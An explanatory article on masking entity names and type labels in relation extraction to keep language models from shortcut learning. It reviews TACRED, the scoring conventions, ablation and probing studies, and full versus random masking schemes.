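# Masking Entity Names, Type Labels and Other Surface Attributes to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Language Models

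## What a shortcut is and what masking is meant to do

In the sentence "Bill was born in Seattle", the relation between Bill and Seattle is "city of birth". A language model trained on labelled sentences can predict that label from the words "was born in", which make the label correct. It can also predict the label from the name "Seattle" alone, if most training sentences that mention Seattle have that label. Both methods give the right answer here, but a model that relies on the name will also predict "city of birth" for "Bill flew to Seattle on Monday", which states no such relation.

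The name is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label correct, so it fails when the data change. Masking, also called delexicalisation, blinding or anonymisation in older papers, is an attempt to prevent this by replacing an attribute of the input with a placeholder, so that the model has to work from what remains. The Seattle sentence comes from *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction* (Zhou and Chen, 2021), which uses it to compare ways of presenting a sentence to a model. In the masked version, the model receives "[SUBJ-PERSON] was born in [OBJ-CITY]", so it cannot learn anything about Seattle from the sentence.

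An entity mention is a word or phrase that names a person, organisation, place or other thing, such as "Bill" or "Seattle". An entity type label, such as PERSON or CITY, is the category that a dataset or tagging program gives to a mention. A typed placeholder, such as [SUBJ-PERSON], hides the name but keeps the type. Entity bias is a model's reliance on which entities a text mentions when it should rely on what the text says about them. *Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that answered "state of residence" for a woman born in Washington state, probably because Washington had appeared only with that relation in the training data.

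The task in all these examples is relation extraction, deciding which relation, if any, a text expresses between two marked entities. Zhou and Chen write the input as a sentence *x* with a subject entity *e*ₛ and an object entity *e*ₒ. The output is one label from a fixed set of relations *R* plus an extra label for "none of these". The answer depends on the pair as well as the sentence. For example, one training sentence is about Irene Morgan Kirkaldy, who was born in Baltimore and later ran a child-care centre in Queens with her second husband, Stanley Kirkaldy. The correct label is "city of birth" for Irene and Baltimore and "spouse" for Irene and Stanley.

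### TACRED

That sentence comes from TACRED, the dataset behind much of the evidence on masking. *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset. It has 106,264 examples and 42 labels: 41 relations, such as "spouse", "founded by" and "title", and the label "no relation", which covers 79.5% of the examples. The large share of these negative examples is deliberate. According to the Stanford NLP Group, which maintains the dataset, they were annotated to keep models from reporting relations in real text where none exist. Some papers give 119,474 examples and 78.7% negatives, the figures in the original proceedings version of the paper, before Zhang and colleagues found and removed duplicates.

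The text is English newswire and web writing from a yearly contest in building knowledge bases. Each year the organisers named 100 people or organisations, and competing systems had to find facts about them. Zhang and colleagues collected sentences that mention these people or organisations and paid crowd workers to mark the two entities and choose the relation between them. The training set (68,124 examples) comes from the 2009 to 2012 contests, the development set (22,631) from 2013 and the test set (15,509) from 2014.

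The builders capped the number of sentences they retrieved for each query entity so that a much-mentioned person like Barack Obama would not dominate. The cap was nine times the number of correct answers that contest systems had found for that entity, up to a maximum of 300. But it doesn't limit how many times the other member of the pair, often a place or a job title, can recur.

The dataset also gives each entity a type. *Improving Relation Extraction by Pre-trained Language Representations* (Alt, Hübner and Hennig, 2019) lists two types for subjects (person and organisation) and 16 for objects, including date, location and title. These types also affected the relation labels, because for most of the data the crowd workers saw only relations compatible with the two entities' types, plus the option that none applied. For a person and a city, the obvious candidates are "city of birth", "city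 of death" and "cities of residence", which have 65, 81 and 374 training examples. A model given only the types PERSON and CITY can therefore narrow 42 labels to a handful, and if it must name a relation, its best guess is "cities of residence".

One of TACRED's builders checked 300 examples by hand and judged 93.3% of them correct. Zhou and Chen report that researchers who relabelled the development and test sets in 2020, producing a version called TACREV, found about 6.62% of the labels wrong. A later version, Re-TACRED, refined the definitions of the relations and relabelled everything. Zhou and Chen suspect that the errors are not random, and that some annotators picked a relation from the two entities without reading the whole sentence. They did not observe the annotators, but infer this from model scores, because showing models the entity types helped much less after the doubtful labels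 were removed. If they are right, some test labels come from a shortcut, and a model that takes the same shortcut gets credit for it.

### How F1 works on this dataset

Papers report TACRED results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision *P* is the share of the relations the model asserts that are correct. Recall *R* is the share of the relations in the answer key that the model finds. Then

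F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

here on a scale of 0 to 100. The convention for TACRED is to pool the examples of all relations before computing *P* and *R* (micro-averaging) and to leave "no relation" out as a class, a rule that Codesota's *Relation Extraction*, a benchmark listing, spells out.

The scoring rule treats "no relation" differently from other labels because 12,184 of the 15,509 test examples carry it. If it counted like any other label, a program that always answered "no relation" would score 78.6. Under the actual rule that program scores zero, because it finds none of the 3,325 relations in the test set. The model that Zhang and colleagues built in 2017, a recurrent neural network from the generation before today's language models, scored 65.1 under the same rule.

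"No relation" examples still affect the score, because predicting a relation where there is none lowers a model's precision. The 2017 model had a precision of 65.7 and a recall of 64.5, which means that it found roughly 2,145 relations, missed or mislabelled 1,180, and wrongly predicted a relation 1,120 times.

Pooling lets common relations dominate the result. "Title" has 500 test examples and "city of birth" has five, so a model could get all five wrong and lose only about 0.15 points of recall. The TACRED score therefore shows almost nothing about how well a model handles the relation in the Seattle sentence. *Beyond the Numbers* (2024), an analysis of relation extraction benchmarks, argues more generally that TACRED is highly imbalanced and noisy, and that a single aggregate F1 can hide how well a model generalises. The scoring can also be wrong. In *About Evaluation of F1 Score for RECENT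 Relation Extraction System*, Olek (2023) re-evaluated a system whose developers had claimed a record 75.2 on TACRED. Correcting errors lowered the score to 65.16, a drop of about ten points in a field where a new method often gains one or two.

### Two other things called masking

Masking has a more familiar use in language model training. In masked-word pre-training, the method behind BERT (a widely used language model that Google released in 2018), the trainer hides some of the words and the model learns to predict them. In masking against shortcuts, the trainer hides names because they distract from the relation the model should predict, and the model does not have to recover them. Peng and colleagues combined the two. They trained a model to recognise when two sentences express the same relation, blanking out each entity mention with a probability of 0.7, and kept the ordinary word-prediction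 exercise in the same training.

Masking for privacy also removes names, but its test is whether a reader can still work out who the person is. If typed placeholders replace "Irene Morgan Kirkaldy" and "Baltimore", the sentence still contains Queens, the child-care centre and her husband's full name. That masking is useless for privacy but adequate for hiding the pair from a relation extraction model. Conversely, a privacy tool might replace each place name with a code that stays the same in every document. The reader no longer sees "Seattle", but a model can learn to associate PLACE-17 with "city of birth" as easily as it learned to associate Seattle with it.

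### The claim of 2017, and the two things it can mean

The best-known argument for masking names in relation extraction is a short paragraph in the paper that introduced TACRED. Zhang and colleagues replaced each subject and object with a token made of its type and role, both to give the model the entity type and to help "prevent a model from overfitting its predictions to specific entities". Their conference slides describe the aim as "focus on relations, not specific entities".

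They did not test this claim. In the paper's ablation experiment, they removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed, but they did not remove masking. The 2017 claim is therefore only a plausible reason for a design choice.

Later papers claimed more for masking. Alt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that limiting the information about entities prevents overfitting and also allows better generalisation to unseen entities. Zhou and Chen wrote that the 2017 paper claimed masking stops overfitting to names and so leads to "more generalizable inference", but the original paragraph does not mention that consequence. The claim that a masked model relies less on names is separate from the claim that it is more accurate on data it has not seen. The two are easy to confuse because "overfitting" covers both ideas, since a model that overfits to names relies on them and does worse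 on new data as a result.

The claim that masking stops a model from relying on names can be true almost by definition. If placeholders replace the names in both training and testing, "Bill was born in Seattle" and "Maria was born in Chicago" become the same string, so the model must give the same answer to both. This requires no experiment to establish, and it doesn't show that the answers are accurate. A program that always answers "no relation" has an F1 of zero, even though its answers don't depend on names either.

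Masking names can remove legitimate evidence along with a shortcut. TACRED has relations for alternate names, which account for 224 of the 3,325 relations in the test set. When a text calls someone first "Ruben" and then "Ruben van Assouw", the similarity between the names is a good reason to think they refer to the same person. Replacing both names with PERSON removes this similarity, and a model that Peng and colleagues trained on entity types instead of names missed the relation in this example.

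The kind of new data also matters. An in-distribution test uses data drawn in the same way as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in a stated way, such as new names or a new domain. TACRED's test set is close to in-distribution. When Zhou and Chen removed every test example containing an entity that also occurs in the training set, only 4,599 of the 15,509 examples remained. The other 70% or so contain at least one familiar name, and whatever a model has memorised about it may still help. Masking could lower scores on those examples and raise them on text with unfamiliar names, and both results would be consistent with the model relying less on names.

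A better score also doesn't show that reliance on names was the problem. The 2017 token replaces the name with the entity's type, so a gain could come from removing the name or from adding the type. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their model often gave a lot of weight to the object's token, because the object's type is so informative about the relation. This may be a sensible use of evidence or a new shortcut.

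Zhou and Chen doubt that entity names should be masked. They argue that the type labels in these datasets are coarse, so a placeholder loses much of what a name conveys. They add that other researchers were at the time improving relation extraction by giving models outside knowledge about the entities, which could hardly help if a model ought to ignore who the entities are. Their own results on unseen names also favour keeping the names. However, a name that is informative in general can still mislead a model that has seen it under only one label, as with the memorised association between Washington and "state of residence".

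## Choosing which attribute to withhold

A labelled sentence gives a relation extraction model several attributes, including the two entity names, their types, which entity is the subject, and all the other words. To find out what each attribute contributes, researchers use input ablation. They train the same model several times, each time on a different part of the input, and compare the test scores. If the score barely changes when the names are removed, the names added little that the model could not get from the rest of the input. If a model that receives only the names still scores well, it can predict the label without the rest of the sentence.

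### The pilot study of 2020

Peng and colleagues ran this experiment on TACRED with five versions of the input. Three versions kept the sentence. The first of these also kept the names, the second replaced each name with its type, such as [person] or [date], and the third hid both names and types, leaving only [SUBJ] and [OBJ]. The other two versions discarded the sentence and kept either the pair of names or the pair of types. The team tested a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older and weaker design; BERT; and MTB, a version of BERT with extra pre-training on pairs of sentences about the same entities. The scores are F1.

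| Model | Sentence and names | Sentence and types | Sentence only | Names only | Types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 54.7 | 59.1 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 29.5 |
| BERT | 68.3 | 68.6 | 57.0 | 46.6 | 27.7 |
| MTB | 69.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 43.3 | 30.4 |

Hiding both names and types lowered BERT's score by 11.3 points, so the entities carry information that the rest of the sentence does not. Restoring only the types raised the score to 0.3 points above where it started. Most of what BERT gained from a name was therefore the entity's type, which BERT can often infer without being given it.

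The names alone scored 46.6, about two thirds of the full score. Names like "Bill" and "Seattle" don't show whether a text reports a birth, a death or a business trip, so much of this score must come from regularities in the dataset. Types account for some of it, since the types alone scored 27.7. The other 18.9 points come from something more specific to the names, but the experiment can't separate the possible sources, which are memorised associations, facts about famous people that BERT learned in pre-training, and legitimate clues like the resemblance between "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw".

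The same mask can help one model and do almost nothing for another. Replacing names with types raised the CNN's score by 4.4 points. Peng and colleagues think the CNN overfitted more to the names because it was worse at using context.

Names and types can also lead to different mistakes even when their scores are nearly equal. When BERT was right with names, it was also right with types 95.7% of the time, but only 68.1% of its wrong answers stayed the same. With names, it failed to identify Bank of America as Countrywide's parent in a sentence reporting the acquisition, possibly because Bank of America appeared in the training set only under "no relation". With types, it predicted the relation "children" between "Natalie Hagemo" and "she" in a sentence in which Hagemo says that she fought the Church of Scientology to give birth to her daughter. The mask had replaced the pronoun with [person],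 so it looked like a second person.

Entities matter more in some datasets than in others. Hiding them lowered BERT's score by 7.3 points on SemEval-2010 Task 8, which covers relations between common nouns, and its accuracy by 10.3 points on Wiki80, which is built from the Wikidata knowledge base. On the biomedical dataset ChemProt, the drop was only 1.5 points. The amount of training data matters too. With 1% of TACRED's training set, about 680 examples, BERT scored 21.1 on full sentences and 22.0 on names alone, so the rest of the sentence added nothing. With 10%, it scored 57.9 on full sentences and 43.3 on names alone. Peng and colleagues argue that a model with few examples has little chance to learn how context expresses a relation, and overfits to names more easily.

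### Errors that appear when names and types are both hidden

To find out why BERT performs so much worse when it sees neither entity names nor types, Peng and colleagues examined the errors it made only in that setting. They sampled 10% of these errors, discarded the mislabelled examples and sorted the rest by hand.

In 42% of cases, the sentence still had a clear pattern and the model missed it. One example calls Jacinto Suarez the "Nicaraguan deputy to the Central American Parliament", which shows that he is a member of that body even with both names hidden, but the model answered "no relation". In 31%, the mask left no readable pattern. One sentence mentions "the leader of the Baptist group, Laura Silsby", where the correct relation is "religion". Without the word "Baptist", a human reader couldn't tell whether the missing word is a religion, a nationality or a political party. The other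 27% became ambiguous. A woman "was transferred to Camp Hope, Iraq", and with "Iraq" hidden, the model predicted residence in a state or province instead of residence in a country.

In 58% of these errors, the mask removed evidence that a careful human would also need. The total score doesn't separate the loss of such evidence from the loss of shortcuts. Type labels would restore much of the evidence in the last two groups, because they distinguish countries from provinces and mark religions. That fits the recovery from 57.0 to 68.6.

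Peng and colleagues read the 42% as a sign that BERT relies on shallow cues to get such sentences right when it has the names. This is plausible, but an ablation can't establish it. As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out, a model trained on part of the input is a different model. Its score shows what information the dataset contains, but not what the model with the full input relies on. BERT may have missed the Suarez sentence because training without entities made it worse at reading such sentences. Feeding masked sentences to the model trained on full ones doesn't solve the problem either, because it wasn't trained on such input, and a strange answer might only reflect that.

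Evidence that the difference matters comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). Models can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples where such guessing works and edited the rest of the input so that the correct label changed. Models trained on full inputs still used the changed context, despite the strong cue in the unchanged part.

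A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a model scores low on partial input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example in which the hypothesis is that a boy is crying. A model that saw only the hypothesis got it wrong, but a model that also saw the last noun of the premise, "camera", got it right. In similar training examples, children in front of cameras are smiling, so "camera" plus "crying" predicts a contradiction. In relation extraction, a name might likewise predict a label only when it appears with a particular verb, and neither the names-only nor the sentence-only version would reveal that.

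### Four masks compared

In 2019 Alt and colleagues had already compared masks that separate the effect of hiding a name from the effect of adding its type. Their model was built on the first GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018. They replaced each entity with an unknown token (the same for every entity), with its grammatical role (subject or object), with its type, or with type and role together. These are the results on TACRED's development set:

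| What replaces the name | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (names kept) | 69.5 | 58.1 | 63.3 |
| Unknown token | 56.9 | 46.3 | 51.0 |
| Role | 63.8 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| Type | 68.8 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| Type and role | 68.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 |

All four masks hide the name equally well, so their scores differ because of what the placeholder adds. Compared with the unknown token, the role adds 5.1 points, the type 16.0, and both together 17.0. Hiding names lowers the score by 12.3 points with the unknown token but raises it by 4.7 with the role and type together. Alt and colleagues weren't sure why the role helps. It may be informative in itself, or it may just mark where each entity is in the sentence. Their input format lists the two entities before the sentence, and with unknown tokens the model can't match either one to its position.

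On the test set, the model scored 62.8 with names and 67.4 with the combined placeholder. Alt and colleagues attributed the difference to overfitting in the model given names, but another of their experiments suggests that the added type labels explain much of it. Without pre-training, the model scored 41.6 with unknown tokens, 43.3 with names and 64.2 with type and role, so names added only 1.7 points over unknown tokens, while the combined placeholder added 20.9 over names. With pre-training, those gains were 12.3 and 4.7 points. A pre-trained model seems to get from the name much of what the type label would provide. For BERT in 2020, the placeholder's gain over names was down to 0.3 points.

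SemEval has no type labels, so Alt and colleagues could only replace its entities with the unknown token, which lowered the development score from 85.6 to 76.9. These entities are ordinary words, as in "The key was in a chest", where the relation is "content and container". Knowing that a chest is a container is a good reason to choose this label, but the same words can also be a shortcut. Alt and colleagues cite an earlier result of 65.1 from training on the two nouns alone, without the sentence.

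### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label from features that a model needs but can't rely on alone. In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is irrelevant because the review stays positive under any other name. The word "not" is needed in an inference example whose premise is that a difference compounds to a hefty sum over time. The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts this premise, and removing "not" would remove the contradiction. A model has to use the word here, and goes wrong only if it predicts a contradiction every time the word appears.

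They define two quantities for a feature *X*ᵢ with value *x*ᵢ and a label *y*. The probability of necessity is

PN = P( *Y*(*X*ᵢ ≠ *x*ᵢ) ≠ *y* | *X*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ, *X*₋ᵢ = *x*₋ᵢ, *Y* = *y* )

and the probability of sufficiency is

PS = P( *Y*(*X*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ) = *y* | *X*ᵢ ≠ *x*ᵢ, *X*₋ᵢ = *x*₋ᵢ, *Y* ≠ *y* ).

*X*₋ᵢ is the rest of the text, and *Y*(…) is the correct label after the change in brackets. PN is the probability that, in an example with the feature and the label *y*, replacing the feature with something else that fits changes the correct label. PS is the probability that inserting the feature into an example with a different label changes the correct label to *y*. Averaging over contexts gives the feature a single PN and a single PS. An irrelevant feature has low PN and low PS, while a feature like "not" has high PN and low PS, which makes it necessary but insufficient. Both quantities concern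 the correct label and don't depend on any model.

Withholding a feature should reduce accuracy if the feature is necessary for the task, but not if it is irrelevant. Joshi and colleagues found this pattern when they removed features from the internal representations of RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT. Removing an artificial cue ("!!" at the end of a sentence) did not significantly change accuracy, but removing word overlap between premise and hypothesis caused a large drop.

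Whether entity names are needed to determine the label depends on the relation. "Bill was born in Seattle" keeps its label if Seattle becomes Chicago, so the city's name is irrelevant, but the names are necessary for "alternate names". Replacing Seattle with France doesn't test the name alone, because it also changes the type, and the correct label changes from city of birth to country of birth. Types are necessary for many TACRED labels because the labels distinguish cities, provinces and countries. They are not sufficient, since "Bill flew to Seattle" has the same two types but expresses a different relation.

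Finer types may carry still more evidence. In *Document-Level Zero-Shot Relation Extraction with Entity Side Information*, Chanthran, Soon and colleagues (2026) matched entities to relations for which their system had no training examples. On five such relations from the RE-DocRED dataset, entity descriptions gave an F1 of 28.1, averaged over relations. Adding coarse types such as ORGANIZATION raised it to 35.1, and adding finer categories such as "banking institution" raised it to 42.3. The scores varied by several points between runs and the experiment didn't test masking, but the results support Zhou and Chen's complaint that coarse placeholders throw away useful information.

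A number's value and its type often need different treatment. In "Ann Lee, 43, runs the clinic", the relation between Lee and 43 is "age", and it would be the same if the number were 51. A model needs to know that 43 is a number, but the value is irrelevant. Checking the claim that a flood killed more than 500 people does require the value. Whether to mask topic words also depends on the task. The name of a religion usually shouldn't decide whether a comment is toxic, although it can matter when the comment attacks that religion's members. If the task is to sort articles by subject, the same name is some of the best evidence.

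Not everyone uses the word "spurious" as Joshi and colleagues do. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two views. Under the first, every correlation between a single input feature and a label is spurious, including the one between "not" and contradiction. Under the second, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. Masking everything that is spurious under the first view would remove a great deal of evidence. Joshi and colleagues' scheme avoids this but takes work to apply, because the dataset doesn't contain the changed examples. A person has to judge their labels, or at least know the task well enough to predict them.

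### Finding shortcuts nobody has named

Besides names, a dataset can contain shortcuts that nobody has thought of testing. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for them in text classification. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. In natural language inference, for example, one program checks whether the hypothesis contains "not", "never" or another negation. Ravuru and Srivastava can then run the programs on the whole sample and count the matches. They discard duplicates and faulty programs, and keep patterns that are associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, this filtering cut 625 proposals to 10.

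A trained model does not necessarily use every pattern in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore look for examples in which a pattern is present but the label it suggests is wrong, and check whether the model predicts that label unusually often. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning. The researchers count the pattern as used if the trained model's probability for the suggested label falls significantly after the rewrite. They audited 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

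By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by up to 15.0 percentage points, and removing negation lowered that of "contradiction" by 7.9. The pattern with the strongest correlation, a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis, made the odds of a contradiction ten times higher. It failed the test on both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee use. This example is weak because the pattern's average effect was 7.4 points, similar to patterns that passed, and it occurs in only 1% of the contradictions, so there may have been too few cases for a significant result. Three other contradiction patterns are better evidence, since BERT used them but they moved RoBERTa's predictions by less than 3 points.

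As a control, they ran the method on film reviews, where it proposed words like "superb" and "excellent". None of the 13 patterns they could test counted as used, even though BERT does respond to praise. The rewriting keeps the review positive, so it replaces "excellent" with other praise that BERT also recognises.

On a dataset of toxic comments, six of the ten patterns contained words for religious, ethnic or other groups, which the method found without a list of such groups. These words are good candidates for masking. But the method also picked out insults like "idiot", and a person has to decide whether those are a shortcut or legitimate evidence. The method can't find shortcuts in topic or style that no short program can express. Its effect sizes are upper limits, because a rewrite may remove several patterns together. Ravuru and Srivastava did not try relation extraction, but "the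 object is Seattle" would be an easy pattern to write.

### Present in the model or used by it

Researchers often look for shortcuts inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the attribute, but the model may not be using it.

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) added artificial shortcuts to a sentiment dataset and tested their effect on two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. In one version, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2". When 99% of the training examples had the capitalisation shortcut, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell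 from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. With the speaker shortcut, Gemma's accuracy was still 84.2%, although a probe could recover the speaker almost perfectly.

Singh proposes to compare two probes, one for the sentiment and one for the shortcut. Each has a vector of weights, and he takes the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

|cos(*w*_c, *w*_s)| = |*w*_c · *w*_s| / (‖*w*_c‖ ‖*w*_s‖).

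A value near 1 means the model represents the shortcut and the sentiment along the same direction, and a value near 0 means it represents them separately. In the final comparison, capitalisation had values of 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, while the speaker prefix had values below 0.01 for both. Singh treats high alignment as a warning that the shortcut is affecting predictions.

However, low alignment does not show that a model ignores an attribute. Llama's accuracy was still 14.0 points lower without the speaker prefix than with it, almost as large a gap as the 15.0 points for word overlap on MNLI. Singh also reports that a training penalty on alignment improved accuracy for capitalisation and word overlap but not for the speaker prefix. The improvement is exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, which is odd enough to warrant replication. For now, the safer way to find out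 whether a model uses an attribute is to change the attribute and see whether the predictions change.

### A decision procedure for "city of birth"

An attribute is a candidate for masking if replacing it with another plausible value leaves the correct label unchanged. For example, a model may need to recognise "city of birth" in sentences about people and cities it has not seen in training. The sentence "Bill, 43, was born in Seattle" contains two names, two types, two roles, a number and a verb. Substituting another person, city or age does not change the label, so the names and the age are candidates for masking. Replacing the city with a country, or "born" with "raised", does change the label, so the types and the verb should stay. The roles should also stay, because in sentences like "Bill's daughter Ann was born in Seattle" the label depends on whether the subject of the relation is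 Ann or Bill.

The next step is to measure how well each candidate attribute predicts the label in the training data. It is best to compare only entity pairs with the same types, because otherwise the effect of the name is mixed with the effect of the type. TACRED has 520 training examples for the three relations of birth, death and residence in a city, and 65 of them are "city of birth". If, to use invented counts, Seattle appeared in ten of the 520 and eight of those were births, the odds of a birth would be 8 to 2 with Seattle and 57 to 453 without it, an odds ratio of about 32. Training would strongly favour memorising such a name. If no city had a ratio far from 1, hiding city names would bring little benefit.

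The next step is to train the model twice, once with names and types and once with types only, so that the name is the only difference. TACRED's test set has only five "city of birth" examples, so a useful comparison needs a larger set with unfamiliar people and cities. It should include sentences like "Bill flew to Seattle", because otherwise a model could do well from the types alone. Swapping the city in these sentences will show whether the model trained with names was using them.

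The final step is to read the errors that only the masked model makes and sort them as Peng and colleagues did. If masking has made many sentences unreadable, the placeholder must restore some of the withheld information, for example by marking pronouns so that a masked "she" no longer looks like another person.

If the masked model does better on unfamiliar cities and makes few new errors, the names should be masked. But the mask can't depend on the relation, because the model has to predict the relation. It can depend on the entity types, which are known in advance. No relation between a person and a city requires the names, so a rule could hide them for every such pair but leave them visible for pairs of people, where the relation might be "alternate names".

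## Ways of withholding an attribute

Methods for withholding an attribute differ in what they give the model in its place, and in whether the model gets the same kind of input in training and in use. The sentence "Bill was born in Seattle and left Seattle at 18" can illustrate all of them. The task is to label the relation between "Bill" and the first "Seattle", and the correct label is "city of birth".

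Even without masking, the input has to show which two entities the question is about. One format that Zhou and Chen tested encloses the subject in "@" signs and the object in "#" signs, so the model receives "@ Bill @ was born in # Seattle # and left Seattle at 18".

### Full masking

In full masking, a program finds the mentions and replaces each with a placeholder, both in the training data and in every text the model processes afterwards. The placeholder can take several forms:

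| Placeholder | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | [SUBJ] was born in [OBJ] and left Seattle at 18 |
| Typed | [SUBJ-PERSON] was born in [OBJ-CITY] and left Seattle at 18 |
| Typed and numbered | @ PERSON-1 @ was born in # CITY-1 # and left CITY-1 at 18 |

The plain and typed versions here hide only the marked pair, so the second "Seattle" stays in the text and the model can still learn to associate it with "city of birth". The numbered version hides every mention of the city but preserves the fact that Bill left the same city he was born in, which would be lost if both mentions became CITY.

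Numbered placeholders were used earlier in reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a document. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) describes a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles and a procedure for anonymising them. A coreference system groups the expressions in each article that refer to the same thing. The procedure gives each group one marker and reshuffles the markers each time it loads the article, in both training and testing.

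A literature review, *Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), reprints an example about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson. "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" both become ent212, and the BBC becomes ent381. The question is which producer will not press charges against ent212, and the answer is ent193. Someone who followed the news could have answered the original question without the article, but has to read the anonymised article to find ent193.

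Shuffling the codes on each pass through the data keeps the model from memorising a code in place of a name. For example, Seattle might be CITY-3 on one pass and CITY-8 on the next.

A placeholder can also reveal the length of the name it replaces. The TACRED model of 2017 repeated the placeholder for each word of the name, so San Francisco became two tokens and Seattle one. Peng and colleagues used a single token for every name to avoid this.

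Another drawback of new placeholders is that a pre-trained model has no vector for them. It has learned a vector for each item in its vocabulary from a large amount of text, but [OBJ-CITY] is not in that vocabulary. Zhou and Chen gave each new token a random vector and adjusted it during fine-tuning, the training on labelled examples that follows pre-training. The model therefore had to learn from TACRED alone that [OBJ-CITY] relates to cities. Writing the type as an ordinary word avoids this problem. Zhou and Chen proposed such a format, "@ \* person \* Bill @ was born in # ∧ city ∧ Seattle #", but it leaves the name visible. They did not include a masked version, such as "@ person @ was born in # city #", in their comparison.

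Typed placeholders also require entity types. TACRED supplies them, but Mtumbuka and Schockaert (2023), in *Entity or Relation Embeddings?*, note that types are typically unavailable in practice, so a tagging program has to assign them. Mtumbuka and Schockaert also found that the usual way of representing a relation, by combining the vectors for the two entities, mostly captures the entities' types. A model may then predict "capital of" whenever a sentence mentions a capital and a country, and a typed placeholder does not prevent this error.

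### The mismatch between masked training and unmasked use

Masking all names in training creates a mismatch if the model is later given ordinary text. In Zhou and Chen's design, a classifier predicts the relation from two vectors, which the language model computes at the positions of the subject and the object. In masked training, those positions always contain placeholders such as [OBJ-CITY]. In ordinary text they contain names such as "Bill" and "Seattle", so the classifier receives vectors of a kind it was not trained on. Some of its training may still carry over, because a language model can represent "Seattle" and [OBJ-CITY] similarly in the same context, but masked training does not specifically encourage this.

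Masking new text in the same way as the training text removes the mismatch between them. However, using the model then requires a program that finds entity mentions, and usually one that assigns types, and any mistakes they make end up in the model's input. *CliCR* (2018) introduces a reading comprehension dataset of clinical case reports and includes a version without entity markings. Marking the entities makes the task easier but less realistic, because a system may fail to recognise them at test time.

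### Random masking

Random masking hides some names and leaves others visible, so the model trains on both. *Matching the Blanks* (Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2019) used it to pre-train the model referred to as MTB in the 2020 pilot study. This pre-training had no relation labels and relied instead on the assumption that two passages mentioning the same pair of entities are more likely than others to express the same relation.

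The model converts a passage *r* into a vector *f*(*r*). The dot product of two such vectors measures their similarity, and the probability that passages *r* and *r*′ express the same relation is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*f*(*r*)·*f*(*r*′))).

The published formula lacks the minus sign, but without it similar passages would get a low probability, the opposite of what the paper intends. The training objective over a collection *D* of passages is to minimise

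*L* = −(1/|*D*|²) Σ [ *s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of passages, and *s* is 1 if the two passages share both entities and 0 otherwise. For a pair that shares both, the term in the sum costs 0.11 if the model gives a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1.

Comparing every pair of passages would take too long, so Baldini Soares and colleagues generated 600 million pairs from English Wikipedia. About half matched, and half were hard negatives, which share only one entity. In their example, two passages match because both mention the programmer Brian Kernighan and his book *Software Tools*. A third mentions Kernighan and the Unix operating system, so it forms a hard negative with either of the others. The labels are noisy. One of the matching passages says Kernighan published the book, while the other only describes the series and some of his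 software.

A model could minimise this loss perfectly without reading the context, just by checking whether the names match. To prevent this, Baldini Soares and colleagues replaced each marked mention with [BLANK] with a probability of 0.7. For the example sentence, this gives four possible inputs:

| Text the model receives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bill was born in Seattle and left Seattle at 18 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
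| [BLANK] was born in Seattle and left Seattle at 18 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% |
| Bill was born in [BLANK] and left Seattle at 18 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% |
| [BLANK] was born in [BLANK] and left Seattle at 18 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |

The model therefore sees both marked names 9% of the time, exactly one 42% of the time and neither 49% of the time. The paper first defines the probability as the chance that a name stays, which would reverse the 9% and the 49%, but then gives 0.7 as the chance of replacement. Peng and colleagues also use the probability to mean the chance of replacement.

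Matching names becomes difficult at this rate. If names are blanked independently in the two passages of a matching pair, a given name is visible in both passages only 9% of the time. In about 83% of matching pairs (0.91 × 0.91), neither marked name is visible in both passages, so the model has to use something other than a shared name.

Hiding every name would completely prevent this name matching, but would create the mismatch described above. Baldini Soares and colleagues left some names visible so that the model could handle later tasks, which don't contain [BLANK]. Peng and colleagues add that a model pre-trained without names cannot learn to infer an entity's type from its name, for example that Seattle is a city.

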